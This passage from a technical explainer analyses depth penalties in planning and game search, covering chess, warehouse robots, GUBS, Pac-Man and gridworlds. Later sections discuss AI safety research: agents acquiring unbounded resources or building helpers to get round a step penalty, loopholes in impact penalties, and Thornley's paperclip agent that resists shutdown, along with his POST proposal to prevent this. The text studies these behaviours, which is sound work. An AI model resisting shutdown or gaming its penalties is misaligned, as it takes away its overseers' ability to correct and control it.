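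In the rook ending from the previous section, pruning does not change the node count up to a depth of 15 plies, because the program has not yet found a mate. At 16 plies it finds the mate in eight, and the pruned search is about 10% smaller. The gap then widens quickly. Going from 19 to 20 plies adds 1.6 million nodes without pruning and 275,000 with it. Pruning adds little to playing strength, since the game is already decided once the program has found a mate, but it speeds up analysis and the solving of mate problems.

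The same test works for any depth penalty if the programmer knows the highest possible utility, U_max. No plan of D actions can score more than U_max − εD, so once the program has a plan with score S, it can ignore every plan with at least this many actions:

(U_max − S) / ε

A mate already has the highest possible utility, so any positive ε lets the program ignore plans that are as long or longer. When the best plan found so far has a lower utility, the size of ε matters. Suppose the robot has found goal A, worth 9 at 2 steps, and the highest possible utility is 10. With ε = 0.2, A scores 8.6 and the program can ignore plans of 7 steps or more. With ε = 0.0000001, it can ignore only plans of more than 10 million steps, so in practice it can't skip any until it finds one worth 10.

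Without a penalty, the program could stop at the first plan worth 10, since no plan can score higher, but that plan might be very long. With a penalty, it must keep searching, but only among shorter plans.

How much this saves depends on how early the program finds a short plan. max_tree's `full` has no such test. Adding one would not help the warehouse robot from the first example as long as "left" comes first in the list, because the routine would still explore the whole five-step route before the two-step one. Raising the horizon one action at a time fixes this, because the program then finds the two-step route at a horizon of 2. With ε = 0.1, that route scores 9.8 and a three-step plan could score at most 9.7, so the search can end there, however long the left-hand route is.

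## Allowing for uncertainty: why a large utility outweighs a small penalty

Most of the plans so far had a certain result. A real robot can miss its dock or drop a parcel on the way, so its program has to weigh the chance of success as well as the value of succeeding. The standard method is *expected utility*, which multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If success is worth U and failure is worth 0, a plan that succeeds with probability p has an expected utility of p × U. Subtracting the depth penalty gives

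score = p × U − ε × expected length

The length is an average too, because the number of actions can depend on chance. If a sticky door opens on half of all pushes, a robot that keeps pushing needs two pushes on average, so the door adds an average penalty of 2ε.

Suppose the dock is worth 10. A two-step route across a busy loading bay gets the robot there 90% of the time, and a twelve-step route around the bay gets it there 95% of the time. The expected utilities are 9 and 9.5, and the longer route takes 10 more steps, so the switching threshold is 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. With ε = 0.1 the robot crosses the bay, and with ε = 0.01 it goes around it.

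The value of the dock, U, would cancel out of the comparison if both routes were certain to succeed, but it matters here because their chances differ. Before penalties, the safer route's expected utility is higher by the difference in probability multiplied by U, so making the dock worth 10,000 raises the threshold from 0.05 to 50. The penalty of 0.1 that used to send the robot across the bay is now far too small to do so.

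### What a small gain in probability is worth

Suppose n extra steps raise the chance of success by Δp. They add Δp × U to the score and cost ε × n, so the agent takes them whenever

Δp > ε × n / U

With U = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.001, a one-in-a-million gain in probability is worth 1 point, which equals the penalty for 1,000 steps. The agent will therefore take up to 1,000 more steps for an improvement that nobody could detect by watching it work. If ε were 0.0000001, the value in max_tree's documentation, it would take up to 10 million.

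The same inequality limits how much safety the agent gives up to save steps. With ε = 0.0000001, a horizon of 100 and a dock worth 10, the agent can choose a shorter plan over a longer one only if the shorter plan's chance of success is at most one in a million lower. A designer who mainly fears that the robot will give up safety to save steps should want U to be large compared with ε.

Uncertainty also means that any fixed penalty might do more than break ties. Probabilities can be arbitrarily close together, so expected utilities can be too, even if every outcome is worth a whole number.

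### Rechecking a finished task

An agent can often raise its chance of success a little by checking its finished work. Suppose a robot has shelved a parcel, with a 10% chance of having chosen the wrong shelf, and ε = 0.0000001. Each check takes one action, and the robot corrects any mistake it finds. It decides in advance how many checks to make.

If each check halves the chance of error, the kth check lowers it by 0.1 / 2ᵏ. That check is worth making when

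U × 0.1 / 2ᵏ > ε

With U = 1, this requires 2ᵏ to be less than 1,000,000, so the robot makes 19 checks. With U = 1,000,000, the limit is a trillion, so the robot makes 39. Multiplying the utility by a million adds only 20 checks, because each check removes half as much error as the one before.

The chance of error may also fall more slowly, for example as 0.1 / (k + 1) after k checks. The kth check then lowers it by 0.1 / (k(k + 1)), and the robot keeps checking while k(k + 1) is less than 0.1 × U / ε. This time the number of checks grows with the square root of the utility.

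| How the error falls | U | Checks | Remaining chance of error | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time | 1 | 19 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000019 |
| Halves each time | 1,000,000 | 39 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0000039 |
| As 1/k | 1 | 999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| As 1/k | 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 0.0000001 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the robot makes nearly a million checks, and the total penalty subtracts 0.1 from a utility of a million. A designer reading the scores would hardly notice the difference.

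A designer who wants no more than ten checks has to make ε at least as large as the gain from the eleventh. With U = 1,000,000, that gain is about 49 points if the error halves with each check and about 758 if it falls as 1/k. The required ε is therefore hundreds of millions of times larger than the penalty in the table in the first case, and billions of times larger in the second. The designer also has to know which of the two patterns the checks follow, or set ε for the slower one.

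### The argument that a modest goal can justify endless effort

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that even a limited goal can lead a very capable agent to seek unlimited resources. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to verify that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then to check again. Each check adds less expected utility than the one before, but the agent keeps checking, and keeps acquiring resources to do so, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

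The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) makes the same argument in *AI Alignment*, the slides for a talk at Stanford. He uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. A 99.99% chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected utility than a 99.9% chance, so capping the utility at 1 doesn't give the broomstick a reason to stop.

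Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, adds the obvious limits to the example's goal. The goal concerns one cauldron, counts only what happens before 1 p.m., and is met if the cauldron is 90% full. But the broomstick's camera may be faulty or its memory wrong, so it can never be certain that the cauldron is full enough. Another bucket always makes it slightly more likely that it is. The deadline limits only how long the broomstick can pour, so until then it does best to exert as much effort as it can.

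The argument rests on four assumptions:

- The agent never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded.
- Some further action always makes success more likely.
- That action costs the agent nothing.
- The agent chooses whichever plan has the highest expected utility, however small the lead.

### Which assumptions a step cost removes

A step cost does not make the agent certain, but rounding can. If the chance of error starts at 10% and halves with each check, the chance of success rounds to exactly 1 at the 51st check in 64-bit arithmetic. With ε = 0, an agent built on max_tree could still keep checking after that, even though it had nothing to gain, as the docked robot kept waiting.

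Whether a further useful action exists depends on the agent. A program like max_tree considers only the actions its programmer listed, up to its horizon. If the list contains "pour" and "stop" but nothing that affects the camera or the memory, pouring is the broomstick's only useful action. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are thinking of agents that can invent new actions, and for those agents it is much harder to deny that a further useful action exists.

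The step cost does remove the assumption that effort is free. Bostrom's own wording allows for this, since it says that the agent could seek unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost". Suppose the agent now has a probability p of having succeeded. Even perfect certainty could add only (1 − p) × U to its expected utility, so it will never plan to take more than this many further steps on average:

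(1 − p) × U / ε

This answers the argument as stated. If the utility has an upper limit and every step carries the same positive penalty, the agent eventually stops, however slowly the error falls. Arbital's *Mild optimization* says an agent would use up all the energy in the universe if, for every prospect, there were a better one requiring slightly more energy. With a fixed penalty per unit of effort, the improvement from further effort eventually becomes smaller than the penalty.

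Utility must have an upper limit, as in the earlier proof that a penalty forces progress. If an agent gets 1 point for every paperclip and can make each in fewer than 1/ε steps, the next paperclip is always worth making. A discount factor doesn't provide the same protection as a depth penalty, which subtracts the full ε for every step, however late it comes. Bostrom notes that if an agent discounts the future, the present cost of sending out another space probe in 100 million years shrinks by the same factor as the value of the resources it brings back.

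The limit can still be enormous. With a 10% chance of error, U = 1 and ε = 0.0000001, the limit is a million steps, or about 12 days at one step per second. Raising U to 1,000,000 raises the limit to a trillion steps, or more than 31,000 years.

The broomstick stops promptly only if ε is larger than the gain from one more bucket, which is 0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009 in Yudkowsky's figures. But ε must also be small enough for the broomstick to start. If filling the cauldron takes 100 buckets, each requiring one action, the whole task scores 0.999 − 100ε, so ε must be below about 0.01. Any penalty between 0.0009 and about 0.01 makes the broomstick fill the cauldron and stop.

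If the cauldron takes 2,000 buckets, no penalty will let the broomstick start but stop it from adding an extra bucket. The broomstick starts only if ε is below about 0.0005, and the extra bucket still adds more expected utility than a penalty that small takes away. A long task spreads its reward over many steps, so one check at the end can add more than an average step of the task. To prevent such checks, the designer would have to set a higher penalty for them than for work.

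The remaining option is to change how the agent chooses. Arbital suggests accepting any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. A plan with a 99.99% chance is then no better than one that just qualifies, so the agent has no reason to keep increasing its effort. But it could still choose a plan that floods the workshop, since that plan also meets the 95% standard. Adding a step cost helps because an agent that chooses the shortest qualifying plan has no reason to pour an unnecessary bucket.

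### What a step count leaves out

The bound on the number of steps doesn't restrict what the agent does in each one. A depth penalty is the same for turning a tap on as for turning it off, even if leaving it on floods the workshop. In Yudkowsky's illustration, people would give a flooded workshop −10 and a death −1,000, but the broomstick's utility includes neither term, and a depth penalty doesn't add them.

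A single action can also set off a great deal of further activity. Bostrom describes self-reproducing space probes that could colonize much of the observable universe after only the first was built and launched. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an edited transcript of Yudkowsky's talk, retells the story of the apprentice, with the broomstick making more broomsticks because they raise the probability of a full cauldron. If the program counts only the first broomstick's actions, the others' actions add no penalty.

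A step penalty can make this kind of delegation more attractive. Take the robot whose chance of error falls as 1/k, with U = 1 and ε = 0.0000001. If it does the checking itself, its best plan is to make 999 checks. The penalty and the remaining risk each reduce its expected utility by about 0.0001, for a total loss of 0.0002. Suppose it could instead spend 1,000 steps building a helper that makes a million checks. The penalty is again 0.0001, but the remaining risk falls to 0.0000001, so the total loss is about half as large. The robot therefore builds the helper, which makes about a thousand times as many checks as the robot would have made itself.

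Arbital raises a similar objection to agents that accept any good enough plan. Such an agent has no reason to prefer a successor that also accepts good enough plans, so it may rewrite itself as a maximizer, or build one, if that is an easy way to meet its standard. The entry suggests that a sufficiently clever and lazy person might likewise end up building an AI to do the work.

The obvious fix is to penalize consequences instead of steps, but this is difficult to define. The version in MIRI's transcript starts by counting how many things in the agent's model of the world an action disturbs. This works until the agent learns that, because of gravity, every movement affects every particle it can reach. Every action then gets the same penalty, as it already does under a depth penalty.

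Yudkowsky next considers penalizing an agent for how far each thing ends up from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. An agent that cures a patient's cancer could then reduce its penalty by making sure the patient still dies. It could also rearrange the atmosphere at will, because the weather is so sensitive that any action would displace the molecules anyway.

Penalizing energy use is a compromise. *Laziness in AI* proposes estimating how many joules the agent would need to reach each goal, and notes that this is closer to limiting the agent's effect on its own reserves than its effect on others. In *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, one reader suggested counting the energy used by everything the agent controls. That would include the helper's million checks, but it would still miss the damage from dropping a lit match, which takes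 little energy and can burn down a warehouse.

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* predicts that if an agent is penalised for thinking, some of the best strategies would dodge or game the penalty. It also argues that a flawed penalty may still be useful, because an agent that searches less hard is less likely to find the loophole. This is plausible for a depth penalty if it is combined with a short horizon. A depth penalty alone does not reduce how much `full` searches, as the first section showed, so a loophole within the horizon remains just as easy to find.

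### When failure is permanent

So far, a failed plan has been worth 0. In many planning problems, the agent can reach a *dead end*, a state from which it can't reach the goal, such as when a robot falls down a staircase. If the agent must keep acting until it reaches the goal, any plan with a chance of a dead end has an infinite expected cost. If every plan carries some risk of a dead end, the program can't use expected cost to rank them.

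*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* offers one solution for failures that carry a finite penalty. In its example, someone has an expensive ticket to a concert in another city and has to fly there that day. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a scheduled flight with a connection is much cheaper but might be late. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the scheduled flight is the sensible choice.

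The program therefore adds a fixed penalty, D, for failure. If this applied only at dead ends, a state from which the agent could still succeed might be rated worse than a dead end. Suppose D = 100 and a state has a single action, which costs 1.01, reaches the goal 1% of the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, which is more than the 100 for a dead end. The paper corrects this by letting the agent give up in any state and accept the penalty. No state can then cost more than D, and the program needs only one extra comparison at each state.

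The charge D plays the same role as U because penalizing failure gives the same ranking of plans as rewarding success, as the first section showed. An agent with D = 1,000,000 will therefore take as many extra steps for a small gain in the probability of success as one with U = 1,000,000.

For some failures, no finite charge seems right. The paper's example is an expedition to the top of Mount Everest, where a dead end means someone dies. In the paper's method for such cases, the program first finds the highest achievable chance of reaching the goal, discards every action that would lower it, and then chooses the plan with the lowest average cost in the runs that succeed. This is the lexicographic comparison of the earlier sections, with the probability of success in place of utility.

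A large enough charge D for failing to reach the goal gives the same result as putting success first, and the paper proves that every problem has some threshold for D above which this holds. For example, if one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, and another costs 1 and reaches it half the time, the threshold is 4. At D = 4, the second action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the first. The agent prefers the second action when D is below 4 and the first when D is above 4. At exactly 4, the choice could depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which the actions are listed.

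The paper gives no systematic way to find the threshold in advance, but guessing worked well in its tests. A charge of 500 gave the same solutions as putting success first on all 21 benchmark problems, and the program found them at least ten times faster. Raising the charge to 500 million increased the running time by at most half. That speed depended on heuristics that detected most dead ends immediately. Without them, the program had to raise a dead end's estimated cost gradually until it reached D, and the running time grew by orders of magnitude.

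*Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) replaces the guess with a formula. The designer sets the lowest acceptable chance of success, and the formula gives a reward for reaching the goal that is large enough to guarantee that chance. In tests on aircraft routing and a block-stacking problem, the resulting plans cost significantly less than plans that put success first.

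### Limiting the total cost instead

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, compare a plan that succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 1,000 with one that succeeds 89% of the time at a cost of 1. An agent that puts success first chooses the first plan, accepting an extra cost of 999 for one percentage point, and would do so however large the extra cost was. A finite charge D avoids this, but for every D there is some problem in which the agent chooses the plan with the lower chance of success.

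Their alternative, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), gives each run the score

u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and u(C) if it doesn't

Here C is the total cost of the run, and u is a function that falls as C rises but stays within a fixed range. If K is larger than the width of that range, every successful run scores higher than every failed one, whatever their costs. Among successful runs, the one with the lower cost scores higher.

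When plans involve chance, GUBS still lets the agent accept a lower chance of success to reduce cost, but it limits how much lower. If the range of u is 1, the agent never chooses a plan whose chance of success is less than K / (K + 1) times that of another available plan. This limit holds in every problem, so the designer can set K without knowing the costs. In the example above, any K over 89 guarantees that the agent chooses the 90% plan.

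In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, Crispino, Freire and Delgado illustrate the guarantee with a traveller who has to reach an airport by 11 p.m. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, leaving in two hours with probability 0.998, and doing nothing never succeeds. If the designer sets the minimum ratio at 0.998, GUBS may choose either departure time but can never choose to do nothing. With a finite penalty D instead, doing nothing becomes the best choice if D is small enough.

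### One river, three different choices

Freire and Delgado test the methods on a person who has to cross a river above a waterfall. The criteria disagree even in a simpler version. A robot can walk to a bridge and cross safely in 400 steps, swim across in 100 steps with a 95% chance of success, or give up. Each step costs 1. For GUBS, let K = 2 and u(C) = 100 / (100 + C), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the total cost C grows. A failed run accumulates cost forever, so its u is 0.

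With a failure charge of 80, the bridge costs 400, swimming costs 100 + 0.05 × 80 = 104, and giving up costs 80, so the robot gives up. If it instead puts success first, it takes the bridge. Under GUBS, the bridge scores 2 + 0.2 = 2.2, swimming scores 0.95 × (2 + 0.5) = 2.375, and giving up scores 0, so it swims.

A different charge would change the first result. The robot gives up if D is below about 105, swims if D is between that and 6,000, and takes the bridge if D is higher. The difference between the methods becomes clearer if both crossings take ten times as many steps:

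| Criterion | Bridge 400 steps, swim 100 | Bridge 4,000 steps, swim 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure charge of 80 | Give up | Give up |
| Failure charge of 1,000 | Swim | Give up |
| Failure charge of 10,000 | Bridge | Swim |
| Success first | Bridge | Bridge |
| GUBS, K = 2 | Swim | Bridge |

As distances grow, a robot with a failure charge becomes less willing to take extra steps for a better chance of success, while a robot using GUBS becomes more willing. Once both routes are long, u is close to 0 for each, so the 3,000-step difference hardly matters and the GUBS robot chooses the route with the extra 5% chance of success. That suits a rescue robot, but if each step uses expensive fuel, the failure charge describes the situation better because the 4,000th step costs as much as the first.

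GUBS also makes the best action depend on the total penalty the agent has already accumulated, so a planner has to store this total along with the state. Crispino and colleagues store it in a search that simulates many runs from the current state and averages their scores. A programmer could adapt max_tree by replacing ε × depth with a function like u, because each node already has a depth. An agent that replans would also need to add the steps it has already taken to that depth, since each new search starts from depth 0.

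The choice of criterion also affects rechecking. An agent that puts success first will recheck its work for as long as each check makes success more likely, because it compares costs only between plans with equal chances of success. A bounded cost like the one in GUBS can have the same effect. Freire and Delgado's experiments use a u that shrinks by about 10% with every step. After a task of 400 steps, another step lowers u by less than a billionth of a billionth. If the agent can then recheck its work, and its chance of error falls from 10% as 1/k, every check raises its expected utility, so it never stops. With the slower-falling u from the river example, it would stop after about two dozen checks.

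## Checking what the agent does when it can end early

The robot at the end of the last section kept checking its work forever because its penalty faded away. If the penalty never fades, an agent can instead gain by ending the run early, even with a bad result, because it is penalized for every step until the run ends.

### When a bad ending beats carrying on

Suppose a robot's run continues until it reaches one of two endings. The dock is worth 10 and lies n steps away. An open loading pit lies right beside the robot, and driving into it ends the run at once with a utility of −5. Call the good ending's utility G and the bad ending's −B. Carrying on scores G − ε × n, so the robot prefers the pit when

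−B > G − ε × n

This is the same as n > (G + B) / ε. The robot drives into the pit only if the dock is more than 150 steps away when ε = 0.1, or more than 15 steps away when ε = 1. If the bad ending takes m steps to reach, n − m replaces n, and the condition becomes the switching threshold from the section on sizing the penalty.

An agent built on max_tree would usually avoid the pit, because it can stop anywhere without further penalty. Standing still scores 0, which is better than −5 at any positive ε. The condition matters when stopping doesn't end the penalty, as in most games and many reinforcement learning tasks, where the penalty continues until the run ends.

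Uncertainty makes it easier to meet. Suppose the robot reaches the dock with probability p and otherwise ends up in the pit anyway, after n steps in either case. It then prefers to drive into the pit immediately when

p × (G + B) < ε × n

For a dock 30 steps away and ε = 0.1, the robot gives up when its chance of success, p, is below 20%. With ε = 0.0000001, it gives up only when p is below one in five million. But if p is 0, the left side is 0 and every positive ε meets the condition. Even a penalty small enough only to break ties therefore makes an agent hurry to a bad ending once it sees no way to succeed, because all its endings then have the same utility and differ only in length.

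### Why Pac-Man runs at the ghost

A well-known programming course contains an agent that does this. John DeNero and Dan Klein created most of the Pac-Man projects at the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities reuse them. The player moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts, and loses one point per move. James Madison University's *Project 3*, a 2024 version of the assignment, calls this loss a "constant penalty for living".

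Students write two search agents that predict the ghosts' moves differently. The *minimax* agent assumes that every ghost makes the move that is worst for Pac-Man. The *expectimax* agent assumes that the ghosts move at random, and averages over their possible moves. In a small maze called the trapped layout, the minimax agent runs straight at the nearest ghost.

George Mason University's *Project 2* asks students to play ten games there with each agent, searching three moves ahead. The minimax agent always loses, while the expectimax agent wins about half its games. Stanford University's *Pac-Man, now with ghosts* gives the expectimax agent's scores as −502 for a loss and 531 or 532 for a win, so with wins and losses evenly split, it averages about 15 points a game. The minimax agent averages about −500.

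Both agents lose one point per move, so the step penalty alone cannot explain the difference. The game subtracts 500 points when a ghost catches Pac-Man. Suppose running at the nearest ghost ends the game after one move, with a score of −501, and a failed escape ends it after two, with a score of −502. If Pac-Man is still alive after three moves and has eaten nothing, the score is −3. The table compares the two choices, assuming an even chance of escape for the agent that expects random ghosts.

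| Forecast | No charge | One point per move |
|---|---|---|
| The ghosts always catch Pac-Man | Ghost −500, escape −500: list order decides | Ghost −501, escape −502: runs at the ghost |
| Pac-Man has an even chance of escaping | Ghost −500, escape −250: tries to escape | Ghost −501, escape −252.5: tries to escape |

The minimax agent's pessimistic forecast rates every choice as equally bad, so the penalty per move makes it choose the quickest loss. With this penalty, Pac-Man tries to escape if its estimated chance of survival is above about 0.2%. An agent that estimated an even chance would run at the ghost only if the penalty were more than about 167 points per move. Removing the penalty would not reliably make the minimax agent try to escape, because its options would then tie and the order of its action list would decide between them.

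In another small maze in the assignment, a deeper search can cause this despair. The value of the starting position is 9 if the agent searches one move ahead, 8 for two moves, 7 for three and −492 for four. The first three values fit a 10-point pellet minus one point per move. With a four-move search, the agent finds that perfect ghosts can always catch Pac-Man. The value −492 fits eating one pellet and losing on the second move, because 10 − 2 − 500 = −492. Surviving until the fourth move would give −494, so the agent plans to lose two moves earlier than it has to. The course's own agent still won 665 of 1,000 games at this depth, because the ghosts in those games moved at random.

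The step penalty also does less to speed up ordinary play than a designer might expect, because every line of play that reaches the search horizon carries the same penalty. Pac-Man loses a point every turn, even when standing still, and only a line that ends the game sooner loses fewer points. Eating a pellet now or two moves later gives the same total if both moves fall within the horizon. According to George Mason University, the minimax agent is good at staying alive on larger boards but often thrashes about, sometimes right next to a pellet that it doesn't eat.

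### From careful detours to the losing exit

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* shows what happens as the penalty per step grows. In its example, a robot starts at the bottom left of a grid four squares wide and three high, with one blocked square. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. Each move has an 80% chance of going in the intended direction and a 10% chance of slipping to each side. If the robot hits a wall, it stays where it is. Every square that isn't an exit gives a reward R, so a negative R is a depth penalty with ε = −R.

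The ranges below come from the third edition (2010), which the University of Waterloo's *CS 486/686 Lecture 21 Markov Decision Process* also uses. A policy must specify an action for every square because a slip can take the robot almost anywhere.

| Reward per step, R | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits forever |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk of slipping into the losing exit |
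| −0.04 | Takes the long way round but accepts a small risk on two squares |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortcut past the losing exit |
| Below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the losing one |

With the smallest penalties, the robot avoids the losing exit even if that means staying in place for many steps. On the square to the left of that exit, it steers left into the blocked square. It usually stays where it is, and any slip takes it up or down, never into the exit. It may hit the blocked square many times before it gets away (Gao, 2021, *Lecture 18 Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*). At R = −0.04, the penalties for waiting are too high, so the robot moves up towards the winning exit and accepts a 10% chance of slipping into the losing one.

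A deadline can make an agent take the same risks even without a penalty. In an example from the University of Waterloo, a robot is three squares from the winning exit by the shortcut. With three steps left, it has to take the shortcut to have any chance of winning, but with 100 left it can safely go the long way round.

The table leaves gaps between its ranges, and one of them hides the first deliberate loss. Consider a robot in the bottom right corner, directly below the losing exit. It can go up and lose, or go left and make its way round to the winning exit. Solving the equations for this grid shows that, once it has moved left, the rest of that route takes 3.82 steps on average. Because some slips lead to the losing exit, the average value of the exit it reaches is 0.73. The robot therefore prefers to lose when

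−1 > 0.73 − 3.82 × ε

or when ε is above about 0.45. This is the early-ending condition again, with averages in place of G and n. A designer who read only the last row of the table might think that the losing exit was unattractive until the penalty reached 1.63.

On the square to the left of the losing exit, the robot is one step from losing and two from winning. If moves never slipped, the switching threshold would be (1 + 1) / (2 − 1) = 2. With slips, it is about 1.65. The fourth edition of the textbook (2020) gives −1.6497, while the third gives −1.6284. Solving the equations confirms the fourth edition's figure.

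The correction also settles a disagreement between lecture notes about what the robot should do on this square when the reward is below −1.6284. Gao has it head for the winning exit, because that is better on average. University of Waterloo's *CS 486/686 Lecture 14 Markov Decision Process* has it step into the losing exit. Heading for the winning exit is correct between −1.6497 and −1.6284, and stepping into the losing exit is correct below −1.6497.

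Editions also differ in when they apply the penalty. Hahsler's *MDP* implements the newer edition's version, in which the move into an exit carries no step penalty. The starting square is then worth 0.745, which is one penalty of 0.04 more than the 0.705 in Gao's notes. Every policy that reaches an exit gains the same 0.04 from any square, so the robot's choices stay the same.

*Making Complex Decisions*, the third edition's chapter on this grid, includes an exercise in which readers find every reward R at which the best policy changes. The exercise comes with the hint that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with R. Each policy is therefore a straight line whose slope is its average number of steps, and the best policies form the upper envelope of these lines, like the plans in the section on sizing the penalty. As the penalty rises, the robot chooses policies with shorter average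 runs, first giving up safety and eventually the winning exit.

### Losing quickly or slowly

A programmer who wants an agent to win quickly must also decide whether it should delay a loss. The chess rule described earlier scores a win as WIN − ply and a loss as −WIN + ply, so the losing side prefers a later defeat. With a uniform depth penalty, it prefers an earlier one. The table compares a loss after two moves with a loss after ten, counting each player's move separately.

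| Scoring rule | Loss after 2 | Loss after 10 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score at any length | −1,000 | −1,000 | None |
| Depth penalty, ε = 1 | −1,002 | −1,010 | Lose quickly |
| −WIN + ply, WIN = 1,000 | −998 | −990 | Lose slowly |
| Discount factor, γ = 0.99 | −980.1 | −904.4 | Lose slowly |

The chess rule follows from treating one player's score as the negative of the other's. If White gains a point by winning one move sooner, Black loses a point, so Black tries to delay the loss. In the Pac-Man course, the ghosts also minimise Pac-Man's score, but Pac-Man loses a point for each extra move. The minimax agent therefore assumes that a ghost would rather capture Pac-Man late than early, and if it predicts that capture is unavoidable, it prefers to be caught early.

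A discount factor also makes an agent prefer later losses. One justification, from Gao, is to read γ = 0.9 as a 10% chance of never reaching the next state. Delay is worthwhile if something else might end the run before the loss arrives, but discounting makes the agent waste time when the loss will come however long it waits.

Delaying makes sense when an agent expects to fail but may be wrong, because a human opponent can overlook a checkmate and a person can sometimes rescue a robot that is still working. If the agent has certainly failed and is using something valuable, such as a machine that another job needs, it is better to end quickly. Even then, the designer should provide a harmless way to give up, like the fixed failure charge in the previous section, so that the robot beside the loading pit can report failure instead of driving in.

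To make a max_tree agent delay its losses, the programmer could subtract ε × depth from positive utilities and add it to negative ones. The zero point then matters, because it determines which outcomes the agent hurries toward and which it delays. ε × horizon also has to stay below the size of the smallest loss, or a late loss could score better than a draw. With ε = 0.1, a loss worth −0.5 that comes after ten steps would score −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, while a draw scores 0. Stockfish's mate scores, described earlier, meet this requirement easily.

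Even a correct delaying rule can produce silly play. Chess programmers complain about "spite checks", in which an engine facing certain mate gives away its pieces one after another to check the enemy king and postpone the end. This achieves nothing against another engine, which takes the pieces and still finds the mate. A human might have missed the mate, but has now won so much material that the engine loses anyway. One suggested remedy is to estimate how many moves ahead the opponent can see, treat all mates beyond that point alike, and choose between them by the material left on the board.

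Spite checks also cause a problem that no scoring rule for mates can fix. Suppose an engine can capture a rook but will then face unavoidable mate. If it can delay the mate past its search horizon with a few checks, the capture looks good. The search never reaches the mate, so scoring it as −WIN + ply or −WIN − ply makes no difference. The problem is worse in shogi, where players can drop captured pieces back on the board and so have many checks that sacrifice little. Deeper searches have made it less noticeable in chess.

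### Agents that care how long their run lasts

So far, the agent has ended its own run, but people may also want to end it by shutting the agent down. An agent that has a preference about the length of its run has a reason to interfere with the shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) argues that it is safer to train agents that have no such preference.

In Thornley's main example, people want to shut down an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If the agent doesn't resist, it makes one paperclip and then has a 90% chance of being shut down early. If it isn't shut down early, it makes two more before a later shutdown. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip, but the chance of early shutdown falls to 10%. Not resisting gives an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips and resisting gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an agent that maximises the average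 resists.

A depth penalty can change this choice, but not reliably. The run lasts 1.1 steps on average if the agent allows shutdown and 1.9 if it resists. With a penalty of ε paperclips per step, the two choices tie at ε = 0.75, where 1.2 − 1.1ε = 1.8 − 1.9ε. Above that, the agent allows shutdown. But the second step produces two paperclips, so if ε is above 2, the agent would rather skip it. Above 3.25, it would give up a paperclip to raise the chance of early shutdown by 80 percentage points.

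The safe range from 0.75 to 3.25 exists only because the agent loses a whole paperclip by interfering. As that loss gets smaller, the range shrinks towards the single value 2, which itself changes whenever the value of the next step's work changes. Similarly, two theorems that Thornley cites show that, under conditions that seem innocuous, an agent will rarely be indifferent between a longer run and a shorter one, and any small improvement to either will end the indifference.

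### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes giving the agent *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent may prefer three paperclips to two if both runs last equally long. It has no preference between runs of different lengths, and Thornley defines having no preference as choosing at random.

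Under POST, improving a run never makes the agent prefer it to one of a different length. If the two runs were merely tied at 5, raising one to 6 would make the agent prefer it. A single utility number cannot represent this lack of preference, so a program like max_tree, which keeps one `max` for each node, would need another way to compare plans.

Agents rarely know how long a run will last, so Thornley extends the idea to choices where the length is uncertain. The agent compares its options separately for each possible length. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown gives one paperclip instead of none if the run is short, and three instead of two if it is long. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it, even though resisting has the higher overall average.

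Deriving this behaviour from POST requires the further assumption that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities. Thornley's example is an ice cream shop that spins a wheel to choose a free flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours has no reason to bribe the server to bias the wheel. Thornley expects training to teach competent agents to avoid such bribes too, since paying for a change the user doesn't care about wastes the user's money. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about future agents and not part of the proof.

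### How such an agent can still finish quickly

An agent with POST can still prefer to finish its task early, because finishing the task is different from being shut down. Suppose the warehouse robot's run lasts ten steps whatever it does. If the penalty stops when the robot docks, docking at step 2 scores 9.8 and docking at step 5 scores 9.5, so the robot docks early. POST allows this preference because both runs have the same length.

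If the penalty instead continues until shutdown, each run loses 10ε. Both score 9, and the penalty no longer rewards speed. Shutting the robot down as soon as it docks would create another problem, because every quicker run would also be a shorter one. The designer has to let the run continue after the task ends. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose using an ordinary discount factor to make the agent finish sooner.

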